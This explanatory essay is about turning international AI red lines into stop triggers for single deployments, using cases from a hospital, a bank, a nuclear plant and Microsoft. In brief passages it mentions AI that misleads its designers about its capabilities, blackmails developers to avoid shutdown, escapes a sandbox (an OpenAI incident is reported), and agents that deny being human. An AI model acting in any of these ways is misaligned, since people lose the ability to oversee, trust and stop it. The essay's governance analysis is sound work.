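# From international AI red lines to stop triggers for individual deployments

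## What is an AI red line, and what is a stop trigger?

An AI red line is a prohibition on a use, behaviour or capability of artificial intelligence that its supporters consider unacceptable whatever the benefit. Since 2021, UN agencies, governments, scientists and campaigners have proposed many, including bans on machines deciding to use nuclear weapons, governments using AI to score their citizens, and systems copying themselves without human permission. These red lines concern AI in general, but an organization that runs AI, such as a laboratory, bank or hospital, must decide whether a particular system may keep running. To decide, it needs a stop trigger, which is a condition written down beforehand. If the condition is met, the organization must block, suspend or end the deployment.

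Suppose a hospital puts a chat assistant on its website to answer patients' questions about their bills. The assistant can read appointment and payment records but not medical notes. This is a deployment, meaning one AI system put to a stated purpose, for stated users, with stated access to tools and data. The hospital is the deployer, the organization that puts the system to use under its own authority. The developer is the company that trained the underlying model and offers it to others, such as OpenAI or Mistral. A laboratory whose staff work with its own model is both. If the hospital later lets the same assistant renew prescriptions, that is a second deployment, with the same model but quite different risks.

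Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began at the United Nations in September 2025. Their list of possible red lines includes a ban on AI systems that deceive users into believing they are dealing with a human. The hospital could turn this red line into a stop trigger: if the assistant sends even one patient a message claiming to come from a human member of staff, the duty manager takes the assistant offline within the hour. The staff compare an indicator, something observable that they measure (here, the log of sent messages), with a threshold, the value that sets off the trigger (here, one message). Nobody has to work out in that hour what deception is or how much money the assistant saves.

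### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

The campaign's organizers sort red lines into two groups: lines on uses, which govern how people and organizations may employ AI, and lines on behaviours, which govern "what the AI systems can do". That phrase could mean what a system does or what it is able to do. Anyone who has to switch systems off will want to know which is meant, so it is safer to separate three kinds of red line: those on uses, those on what systems do, and those on what systems are able to do.

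A red line on a use restricts people. The technology may be perfectly able to do the forbidden thing. Mass surveillance is the first example in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that invites its readers to join the campaign: a system may be capable of watching a public space, and the rule forbids anyone to deploy it for that. The Global Call's list has six lines on uses. They would forbid people to

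- hand nuclear launch authority or critical command decisions to AI,
- use weapons that kill without meaningful human control,
- run social scoring or mass surveillance,
- pass an AI system off as a human,
- generate child sexual abuse material or manipulate minors,
- manipulate whole populations with systems more persuasive than human experts.

A red line on a behaviour restricts what the system may do, whatever its user wants. In an example from the article on the OECD site, an owner asks an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to help with home security. The agent must still not track the neighbours' movements. Likewise, a model must refuse to help with biological weapons even when the user tries a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around the refusal.

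A red line on a capability restricts what a system could do, whether or not it has ever done it. The clearest examples are in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), produced by the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between senior scientists from China, the United States and elsewhere. The statement says that no AI system "should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval ...". Under that wording, a system is over the line once a tester shows that it could copy itself, even if it never does so afterwards. The line on cyberattacks also restricts a capability. The line on power restricts conduct, since no system "should take actions to unduly increase its power and influence". The line on weapons restricts an effect on other people, since no system should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design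 weapons of mass destruction. Checking that requires knowing what the same people could do without the system.

The scientists' fifth red line is that no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four. This line deserves more attention than it usually gets, because if a system can mislead them this way, a clean test result is no longer evidence, and every stop trigger that relies on tests fails.

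The Global Call's four examples of "behaviours" are mostly about capabilities. They cover cyberoffensive agents "capable of disrupting critical infrastructure", systems that facilitate weapons of mass destruction, systems capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without authorization, and systems that people cannot immediately shut down after losing control of them (the campaigners call this the termination principle). The campaigners would forbid developing, releasing or deploying any such system. That is a sensible way to write a rule, but it means that a deployer who monitors only what its system does will miss most of the list.

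The risk that the hospital's assistant passes for a person can illustrate all three kinds of line. If managers instruct the assistant to sign its messages "Anna, billing team", they have crossed a line on use, and anyone who reads the instructions will see it. If the assistant claims to be Anna without any such instruction, it has crossed a line on behaviour, and the evidence will be in the message log. If the hospital gives the assistant a voice that callers cannot tell from a person's, the assistant has crossed a line on capability, which only a test with listeners would establish.

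The kinds overlap in practice. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). He said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or that blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". He treated these acts as proof of capability. His first example had already happened. In July, OpenAI confirmed that one of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a closed test environment, and reached the systems of the company Hugging Face.

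### The international texts and whom they bind

Most of the discussion draws on six texts. The entries below on the UNESCO, US–China and Council of Europe texts are based on summaries by the Global Call's organizers.

| Text | Who stands behind it | What it would rule out | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | All 193 member states | Social scoring and mass surveillance with AI | A recommendation to states, not a treaty |
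| IDAIS statement (March 2024) | Scientists | Five lines on replication, power, weapons, cyberattacks and deception | None |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 20 technology organizations | Severe risks beyond thresholds that each company sets | Voluntary pledge |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (open for signature since September 2024) | States that join | AI incompatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Binding treaty |
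| US–China statement on nuclear decisions (2024) | Two heads of state | AI making decisions over the use of nuclear weapons | Political statement |
| Global Call for AI Red Lines (September 2025) | Over 300 prominent figures and 90 organizations | Nothing itself; it is an appeal to governments | None |

The more legal force these statements have, the less precise they tend to be. The Council of Europe's convention is the only treaty among them, and its duty is the broadest, since it requires states to ensure that AI is compatible with human rights. The IDAIS scientists could be far more specific because they were committing nobody. UNESCO's members agreed on two recognizable prohibitions, but each government can decide what counts as social scoring and what to do about it. The campaigners go slightly further than the nuclear statement. Their summary of what the two presidents agreed covers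 decisions over the use of nuclear weapons, but their example of a red line adds "critical command-and-control decisions", a much broader category that could include the software that sorts warnings for the officers on duty.

The Seoul commitments come nearest to a stop trigger because companies made them and they concern thresholds. At a summit in Seoul, leading AI companies pledged to "set out thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would, "unless adequately mitigated", be "deemed intolerable". Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement at the same summit that similarly referred to thresholds developers must not cross without effective mitigation.

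That qualifier makes the Seoul wording a different sort of rule from a red line in the campaigners' sense, which marks something "too dangerous to permit under any circumstances". The Seoul wording forbids no capability as such. A company may build and sell a model that could do terrible things if it has adequate safeguards, meaning measures that lower the risk of a deployment, such as restricted access, filtering or monitoring. The company that wants to sell the model also judges what is adequate.

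There is still a fair case for the qualifier. A model that finds security holes is useful to the people who fix them, and a flat ban on the capability would take it from defenders too. The alternative is also harsher than it sounds. IDAIS wanted developers to carry the burden of proof, through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs", and *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* takes the same position. The article says that many developers of today's large language models probably cannot prove that their systems will stay within a given line, because the models' inner workings are opaque and people keep finding jailbreaks. It argues that the safety requirement should follow from what humanity needs, and that developers who cannot meet it should redesign their systems. Taken literally, that would keep a large part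 of the present industry off the market, which makes it easy to see why twenty companies signed the version with the qualifier.

### Where the end-2026 deadline stands

The Global Call's signatories asked governments for an international agreement on red lines that would be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The organizers proposed that the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance produce a document in July with a set of clear and verifiable lines. By December, either the General Assembly would pass a resolution inviting negotiations or willing ministers would issue a joint statement to launch them. With five weeks of the year left, the UN Secretary-General was still asking governments to begin talks on something looser than a list of prohibitions.

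The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Red lines were among the themes, according to *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (United Nations in Ukraine, 2026). The campaigners had placed their hopes in this meeting. But *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) explains that the General Assembly set up the Dialogue in August 2025 as an informal, non-negotiating forum where participants exchange practices and review scientific evidence. The next meeting is due in May 2027.

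World leaders are already paying attention to AI. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about it at the General Assembly's high-level week in September, up from three in 2017. On 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres closed a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, by calling on member states to start discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework", as quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He wants it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That is about eleven months after the campaign's deadline, and he leaves office at the end of December.

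Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* describes the summit's closing declaration as a political appeal and finds no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. If the news aggregator Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill correctly, he presented the framework as a structure on which countries can build their own safety institutions, not as a treaty or a regulation. Governments could deliver the framework on time without agreeing on a single thing that AI must never do.

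France holds the presidency of the G7, the group of large industrial democracies, until 31 December. On 9 November President Macron gathered about fifty participants to follow up on contacts between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian in June. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands were the first states to sign. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders.

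ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the fullest account of its contents. Developers promise to publish what they know of their models' capabilities and risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and to set up mechanisms for interrupting the models' operation. Signatories will also work on a common evaluation framework, with special attention to cyberattacks, to nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and to loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral all signed. According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French presidency's communiqué gave neither a timetable nor sanctions. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported that CeSIA, which co-manages the red lines campaign, complained that the text lacks teeth.

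The United States and China have moved faster but put less in writing. In September the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the key passages from both sides. Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. This would go well beyond the nuclear statement of 2024. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that the agreement does not appear in any written statement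 from the talks ("SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI). According to the Chinese news agency, Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control.

Two days after Shenzhen, states had a chance to write part of this down at a UN conference in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons. Negotiations on these weapons began earlier than on any other red line on the campaigners' list. The conference ended with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028. Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to start in 2026, and seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed launching them. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blame Russia and the United States for the weaker result.

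The record of 2026 only partly supports the campaigners' argument that red lines are the lowest common denominator, on which even rivals can agree. The campaigners point to the Biological Weapons Convention, which states concluded during the Cold War, but in 2026 rivals agreed readily only when the agreement was oral or general. The campaign's workshops fit this pattern. The same six areas of concern, including loss of control and mass manipulation, came up at all six meetings in five countries, which the organizers read as a sign of convergence. But the participants had all accepted an invitation to talk about red lines, and they converged on topics, whereas the hard part is agreeing on the wording.

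The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, another of their precedents, looks more apt, because a coalition of middle powers and civil society groups brought it about without the largest military powers. The Paris Call is somewhat similar, as is a Finnish–Norwegian appeal, the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which Gill says 32 states and the European Commission have signed. Both may grow into binding rules, but an organization choosing an AI system this winter cannot count on that.

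### Why organizations have to translate

A treaty binds the states that join it, and it applies to a hospital or a software firm only after a government has turned it into domestic law. The Global Call's organizers expect the same sequence, in which an international agreement is followed by national regulators who license and audit AI systems, with an international body to verify compliance. That agreement has not yet been reached. Some organizations already face other binding prohibitions, notably the European Union's AI Act, which bans certain practices outright. But of the six texts above, only the Seoul commitments apply directly to companies, and a deployer that buys its AI from someone else has not signed them.

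Good law would not remove the need for stop triggers either, because none of these texts specifies when a particular system must be switched off. Published accounts of the Paris Call's mechanisms for interrupting a model mention no condition under which a developer has to use them. In Bridgetown, Barbados' prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that her government needs an emergency switch for the AI it uses, and that the right to tell the seller "no more" should be a condition of purchase. Such a clause would give a deployer the power to stop, but the deployer would still have to decide, preferably before anything has gone wrong, what evidence obliges it to use that power.

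The wording of the red lines is a further obstacle. One IDAIS red line covers systems that "unduly increase" their power. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* asks whether this would include giving a persuasive answer, or requesting more computing power for a harmless task. The paper considers a tighter definition, under which the system must have done something that leaves it substantially more capable of achieving goals in future. An office agent that asks for access to a second database might well meet that definition, but few firms would want to shut it down. Self-replication is easier to define, the paper notes, because copying is an identifiable action with an identifiable result.

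Finally, developers and deployers have different information. The hospital knows what instructions it gave the assistant, who its users are and what the log contains, but it cannot test whether the model could help someone design a pathogen. The developer can run that test before release, but will usually know little about what a billing office does with the model afterwards. Developers have begun to address capabilities in their safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards and to decisions to stop. Deployers have to start from the uses they permit and the behaviour they can observe, and depend on what the developer tells them for the rest.

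## How does a general prohibition become a condition that can be checked?

The hospital's rule against a billing assistant posing as staff fits in one sentence, but the hospital has to make eight decisions to write it. The rule can fail if it leaves out any of them.

1. Fix what the words mean. "Deceive" could cover a lie, a human name or just a chatty tone. If nobody settles this beforehand, staff will argue about it during the incident, when whoever wants the system kept running will favour the narrowest reading.
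2. Trace how this deployment could cross the line. A manager might instruct the assistant to pose as a person, the model might improvise, or the developer might change the model overnight. A hospital that has thought only of its own instructions will check those and miss an assistant that invents a name for itself.
3. Choose an indicator. Without one, the rule depends on a patient happening to notice and complain.
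4. Set a threshold, with a safety margin. "Too many complaints" is not a threshold, because two managers can disagree about whether the assistant has reached it. Without a margin, the alarm comes only after the harm.
5. Fix who measures, and how often. Nobody learns anything from a log that nobody reads, and a team whose targets depend on the system is a poor choice of reader.
6. Name who decides. Otherwise the evidence goes to a meeting, and the system runs until the meeting ends.
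7. State the action. Staff need to know whether to end one conversation, switch off one function or shut down the whole deployment. Without a prescribed action, the measurement only produces a report. Randolph and Rotenberg (2024), in *The AI Red Line Challenge*, make the same point about impact assessments, which in their view have no real consequence unless "no go" is a possible outcome.
8. Write the restart condition. If there is none, the system comes back as soon as enough people miss it. Staff may also hesitate to stop it in the first place, because they cannot see how they would ever get it running again.

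Organizations rarely work through the list in order. If they cannot find an indicator for their definition, they have to go back and redefine the prohibited thing, usually more narrowly.

### Which red lines translate easily

Whether a general prohibition can become a checkable condition depends largely on the wording the organization starts from. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, nine members of its council on the future of AI, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, set out three desirable properties of a red line. Clarity means the prohibited behaviour is well defined and measurable. Obvious unacceptability means a violation does severe harm and clearly breaches social norms. Universality means the line holds across contexts, places and times.

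The council members list nine candidate lines and admit that some are flawed. They identify no such flaws in bans on self-replication or on breaking into computer systems. A ban on advice about weapons of mass destruction is unclear because whether advice is effective depends on what the user intends and already knows. Defamation has grey areas and no common definition across jurisdictions. The groups that the law protects from discrimination also vary by jurisdiction.

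Diplomats drafting a global agreement need all three properties, but a deployer can manage with fewer. A bank in Dublin can take its list of protected groups from Irish law, so a red line that is not universal may still convert well into a checkable condition. An unclear red line is harder to convert, although a narrow purpose for the deployment helps. The hospital cannot judge whether an answer about a pathogen would have helped a particular patient to build a weapon, but its billing assistant has no reason to discuss pathogens, so the hospital can take it offline for doing so. That rule would not work in a university biology department, where people have ordinary reasons to ask about pathogens.

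A violation most needs to be obviously unacceptable when someone has to decide whether to stop the deployment. If everyone agrees that a violation is intolerable, a single one is enough to stop it. Otherwise, the manager on duty will start weighing the violation against the number of patients waiting for an answer.

Harder cases came up in December 2025 at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the rule of law held that year in London. In a closed session, 76 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society in 16 countries discussed risks in seven domains, from manipulation to military escalation. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records the red lines that won notable support, though not full consensus.

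One of these would keep a system off the market if it can shift users' beliefs, or make them emotionally attached to it, on a scale that threatens the autonomy of a large proportion of them. To check this, a tester would need to know how far a belief must shift, how many users count as a large proportion, and how to tell that someone's autonomy is under threat. The participants also could not settle what counts as "material" manipulation, or say how to prove that a system caused a particular psychological harm when the effects differ between people and often appear late.

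Participants did propose an indicator, the uplift study, which compares what people achieve alone, what they achieve with AI, and what AI achieves by itself. Such a study could show that a system persuades better than a human, but someone would still have to decide how much better is too much. Several participants also worried about the industry's demand for quantifiable evidence. They argued that if everyone waits for it, nobody may ever address some of the harms.

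A ban on self-improvement is hard to turn into a condition that can be checked, because self-improvement comes in degrees. AI systems already help to train other AI systems, so the participants expected any limit to look arbitrary. But an arbitrary limit can still work if people know it in advance, as drivers know a speed limit. The greater difficulty is that the developers who would have to stop also know the most about the subject, and will have good arguments for changing the limit.

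A record of approvals is an unreliable indicator of human control over weapons, because an officer who approves every target a system proposes without studying any of them can leave the same record as an officer who studies them all. The participants called approving targets without studying them rubber-stamping, and expected it to remain difficult to detect.

A deployer who can restate a line on behaviour as a line on access will usually find it easier to check. The participants discussed denying advanced models direct access to critical infrastructure, large financial services and the computers that the models run on. The AI could recommend an action but not carry it out without human intervention. An engineer can check much of this by reading the system's permissions before the system has done anything. The participants warned that a capable model might find a back door or persuade somebody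 to let it in, so the engineer should also check a log of the connections the model makes.

### How the EU turned "social scoring" into a test

UNESCO's recommendation leaves governments to decide what counts as social scoring, but the European Union has since given the term a legal meaning. Article 5(1)(c) of its AI Act bans the practice, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025, explain the ban almost word by word.

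The ban applies only if several conditions hold at once. The table shows how they apply to two of the Commission's examples, a municipality that scores its residents' trustworthiness and a car insurer that prices policies using a device that records how customers drive.

| Condition | What the Commission takes it to mean | The municipality | The car insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system | Covers providers and deployers, public and private | Met | Met |
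| The system evaluates or classifies people over a period of time | The score can be a number, a ranking or a label; a one-off rating in a single context is not enough | Met | Met, if the device records driving over time |
| It relies on social behaviour or personal characteristics | Includes paying debts, obeying traffic rules, volunteering | Met: late library books, rubbish put out on the wrong day, too little volunteering | Met: speeding and unsafe driving |
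| The score leads to worse treatment | No particular harm necessary; an extra inspection can be enough | Met: loss of benefits, closer surveillance | Met: a higher premium |
| The treatment occurs in a context unrelated to the data, or is unjustified or disproportionate | A case-by-case judgement | Met: severe penalties for trivial lapses | Not met, if the increase is proportionate to the risk |
| Result | | Inside the ban | Outside the ban |

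Both organizations score behaviour and treat low scorers worse, so only the last condition distinguishes them. A small change in the facts can therefore bring an insurer under the ban. In another of the Commission's examples, an insurance company obtains a customer's spending data from a bank and uses an AI system to set the price of life insurance. The data are unrelated to eligibility for life insurance, so the ban applies.

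The Commission also says that an organization cannot avoid the ban by buying the score from another company, or by adding a human reviewer if the AI's score still plays a sufficiently important role in the decision. A system can be illegal before it has hurt anyone if it is capable of leading to the prohibited treatment.

Applying the phrase "unjustified or disproportionate" still requires a good deal of judgement. *Prohibited practices*, a guide to the ban from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that applying Article 5 always requires an assessment of the individual case. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Enforcement has not yet clarified the wording. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025 and its enforcement provisions since 2 August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under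 the EU AI Act* reported no announced action against social scoring when it was written.

An insurer that wants a stop trigger can avoid much of this uncertainty by keeping its pricing model well away from anything the ban might cover. It could list the data fields the model may use, all of them about driving, and have a program compare the list with the model's inputs every night. If the program finds a field that isn't on the list, the model stops setting prices until a lawyer has reviewed that field. A second trigger could stop the model if it raises any premium by more than a cap calculated from the insurer's accident claims.

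Both triggers will sometimes stop pricing that the law allows, but a computer can check them overnight, which it cannot do with the standard "disproportionate". The nightly records are also useful in an inspection, where the provider and the deployer have to show that the practice is legitimate.

### Limits inside limits at a nuclear plant

The Commission's account of social scoring defines the terms and gives many examples of possible violations, but the insurer still has to work out when to stop and how to start again. Operators of American nuclear reactors have had detailed rules on both for decades. eCFR's *Technical specifications*, section 50.36 of the US federal rules on energy, requires anyone applying for a licence to operate a reactor to propose limits derived from an analysis of the plant's safety.

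The safety limit bounds a quantity such as pressure to protect the physical barriers that keep radioactivity in. If the plant exceeds it, the operator must shut down the reactor, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), review the cause and record how it will prevent a repeat. The operator may not restart the reactor until the NRC gives permission. Such limits come from the safety analysis. In an example from an NRC training text, the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, so the specifications set the limit at 1,325.

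The operator should never reach that point, because an automatic device has to act first. The regulation requires the device to be set so that it corrects the problem before the plant reaches the safety limit. The gap between the setting and the limit is a safety margin.

The specifications also contain operating conditions, which set the minimum equipment that must be working while the reactor runs. If a required instrument or pump fails, the operator has to shut down or follow a remedy that the specifications permit, even if the pressure is normal. A 1980 letter from the NRC explains that these conditions generally require every redundant safety component to work, so that the plant can withstand the failure of any one. Regular tests, calibrations and inspections show whether the conditions are met.

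The operating condition is probably the part most worth copying. An AI deployment depends on its monitoring much as a reactor depends on its gauges, so a deployer should stop the system when the monitoring fails, even if nobody has seen the system misbehave.

Two smaller features are also worth copying. Applicants must give reasons for their specifications, but the reasons do not become part of them. Whoever revises a limit later can find out why it exists, and control room staff do not have to debate it. The specifications are also an appendix to the operating licence (Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*), so the operator cannot quietly relax a limit that has become inconvenient.

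The numbers are harder to copy because engineers can calculate how much pressure a vessel will withstand, but no comparable calculation connects a model's test score to a catastrophe. Pressure also rises gradually, whereas an AI system either tells a customer a particular lie or does not. The margin for such an event has to come from an earlier or less harmful one.

### A bank's voice agent

Suppose a bank in the EU uses an AI voice agent to phone customers about late card payments. The agent has a natural-sounding voice and can agree a new payment date. The relevant red line is the ban on AI that passes itself off as human, which is on both the Global Call's list and the World Economic Forum council's.

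The bank should begin with the law. Article 50(1) of the AI Act already requires providers to design their systems so that people who interact with them directly know they are dealing with an AI. The Act defines a provider as an organization that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A bank that commissions its own agent may therefore be the provider. If the bank uses a vendor's finished product under the vendor's name, the duty falls on the vendor.

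The details are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are also non-binding. Several of them matter to this bank:

- The duty covers calls that the AI starts.
- On the phone, the agent should say at the outset that it is an AI. A special tone is not enough, and neither is a vague word like "assistant".
- The agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is calling.
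- If a customer hands the phone to her husband, he is a new person and needs to be told too.
- The agent must disclose what it is whenever someone asks about its nature, or seems likely to be confused about it.

An exception covers cases where people are obviously dealing with an AI, but the Commission limits it to situations that leave almost no doubt. A bank cannot rely on it if its agent sounds human and its customers include elderly people. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms.

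The duty to tell people that they are talking to an AI has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act this year, postponed only certain parts of Article 50, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026). Under the Commission's guidelines, the extra time, until 2 December, is for putting machine-readable marks on the output of generative systems that were already on the market.

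The duty to disclose is wider than the stop trigger the bank is about to write. If a customer asks "Are you a robot?" and the agent replies "I'm calling about your card", the agent has failed to disclose that it is an AI, but it hasn't denied it. The bank has to correct such failures, but it stops the deployment only for a denial, when the agent has told a customer something false about what it is. A denial is easier to recognize than "impersonation" in general, and hardly anyone at the bank will want to defend one.

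The bank therefore defines a denial as the agent saying or clearly implying that it is human, whether or not anybody asked. "No, I'm Anna from the cards team" counts. A denial is confirmed once a trained employee listens to the recording and agrees that the statement meets the definition.

Next, the bank works out how a denial could come about. The instructions may give the agent a human name and biography. The model may improvise to keep a suspicious customer on the line. The speech recognition may mishear the customer, so that the agent says "no" to a question the customer never asked. The vendor may replace the model without telling anyone. The bank therefore needs a contract clause requiring notice of changes, because reviewing past calls will not show how a new model behaves.

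To measure the indicator, software screens the transcript of every call for questions about the agent's nature and for claims to be human. Employees also take test calls from the agent and ask it, in various ways, whether it is a person. The bank should divide the number of denials by the number of times someone asked. If the agent makes 10,000 calls in a day and 50 customers ask, one denial is 0.01% of calls but 2% of answers, and the second figure is a much better measure of how the agent behaves when asked.

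The threshold is one confirmed denial. A single denial to a customer already crosses the red line, so counting those denials can't provide an early warning. The bank gets its safety margin from test calls with employees, where a denial also stops the deployment, ideally before any customer hears one. Evasive answers are another early sign. For example, three in a day could pause new calls until somebody has found out why. How many test calls the bank needs and how often the software will flag innocent remarks are statistical questions.

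The bank can set an operating condition like the nuclear plant's. The agent may call customers only while the opening disclosure, the recording and the screening software are all working. The trigger is not enough on its own, because a customer who misses the disclosure and never asks may take the agent for a person without the agent ever denying that it is an AI.

The bank's quality team does the measuring. The collections department should not, because its targets depend on the agent's calls. The software screens each call as it ends, and an employee listens to any flagged call within 30 minutes. The team runs test calls every week and after any change to the model, the voice or the instructions. It also occasionally inserts a recorded denial into the transcripts to see whether the software catches it. Without this check, the bank could not tell whether an absence of flags meant that the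 agent was behaving well or that the screening had failed.

Once the employee confirms a denial, the operations manager on shift or a named deputy must stop the agent, and neither has to ask the head of collections. Within 15 minutes, the agent stops making new calls and staff take over those in progress. They save the recording and note which version of the model was running. An employee phones the customer, corrects the false statement and offers to go over any payment arrangement again. The chat assistant on the bank's website keeps running unless it shares the component that caused the denial.

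The agent may resume calling once the bank has found the cause, fixed it and repeated the test calls without a denial, using the customer's original wording among others. Someone outside collections must sign off on the restart. If nobody can explain the denial, the bank can require a safeguard that doesn't depend on an explanation, such as software that recognizes questions about the agent's identity and answers with a fixed, truthful recording. The test calls must then show that the software recognizes the question even when the caller is angry, has a strong accent or asks it as a joke.

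## Which uses can trigger a stop?

The bank stops its voice agent when the agent lies about what it is. A use can also trigger a stop when the agent works perfectly. For example, the collections department might want the agent to phone debtors' relatives and coax the debtors' addresses out of them. Testing the agent would reveal no fault, but if the bank has ruled out tracing people through their families, it must refuse because of the calls' purpose. The EU's ban on social scoring is also based on purpose, so greater accuracy does not make a system acceptable.

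Purpose is hard to observe because it rarely appears in the model's output. A request to translate a phone call looks the same whether the speaker is a suspect wiretapped under a court order or one of a million people whose calls an agency records. Telling these cases apart requires knowing who the customer is, where the recording came from and what happens to the translation.

### Where the trigger can sit

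An organization can act on purpose before it grants access, while the system is in use, or when something about the use changes.

| Form | When it applies | Evidence it needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer screening | Before access | Who the customer is, what it does, who will see the results | Customers who lie, or whose plans change later |
| Usage policy | Throughout | Logs, complaints, press reports, tips from employees | Anything that happens where the supplier cannot look |
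| Contract clause | From signature | Proof of a breach that would stand up against the customer's lawyers | Uses that the wording leaves open |
| Review after a change | When the purpose, customer or data source changes | A record of the approved purpose, and a duty to report changes | Changes that nobody reports |

A usage policy lists what customers may not do, but not what the supplier must do if they do it. Contracts often have the same gap. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), a post about a contract discussed below, says the company "could terminate" if the government broke the terms. Like the right to say "no more" that Mottley wants in purchase contracts, this power permits a stop but does not require one, so it is not yet a stop trigger.

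A deployer can apply all of these forms to itself. The bank would then treat its own departments as customers and screen them, for example by asking the head of collections what the calls are for before giving the agent a list of numbers.

### How a permitted use drifts

In a hypothetical case, a police force buys an AI service to transcribe and translate interviews with suspects. After six months, another unit starts uploading phone calls from prisons. A year later, someone connects a feed of every call in one district, and an analyst adds a search tool that ranks callers by the words they use. The force is now conducting mass surveillance, although the model has not changed and its transcripts are as accurate as on the first day.

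Monitoring the model would not have caught this, because the changes were in the data, the users and what they did with the results. Each change was also small, so a reviewer who compares this month's use with last month's may approve every one. The reviewer has to compare current use with the purpose the force originally approved.

Some of the evidence is easy to collect. An administrator can list which data feeds connect to the service and which units have accounts. Volume is also useful evidence, since a force that conducts 400 interviews a month has no obvious reason to transcribe 40,000 hours of speech. One rule could block any new feed until someone outside the unit has approved it. A second could suspend the service if the monthly volume exceeds three times what the approved purpose should produce. A large murder inquiry might trigger the second rule by mistake, but the force could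 explain that in an afternoon.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025 Microsoft had to decide whether a military customer had drifted across such a line, though it could see little of what the customer was doing. Employees and members of the public worried that the Israeli military was using Microsoft's Azure cloud platform and AI services to harm civilians in Gaza. Microsoft's *Statement on the issues relating to technology services in Israel and Gaza* (2025), published in May, reported that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence of this, or that Israel's defence ministry had breached Microsoft's terms. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read documents.

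In the same statement, Microsoft acknowledged that it cannot see how customers use its software on their own servers, and that it could not see the ministry's government cloud operations, which ran through other providers. The finding of "no evidence" therefore covered only part of what the ministry did.

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian published an investigation with the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025) summarises the investigation, which reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had used Azure since 2022 to store intercepted phone calls between Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Intelligence sources said the unit lacked the infrastructure to store a whole population's calls itself. By July 2025, Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

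Microsoft's terms prohibit the use of its services for mass surveillance of civilians, so on 15 August it announced a second review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with technical consultants. The investigators did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that they worked from Microsoft's own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Evidence in these records about the ministry's storage use in the Netherlands and its use of AI services supported "elements of" the Guardian's account. Smith also acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

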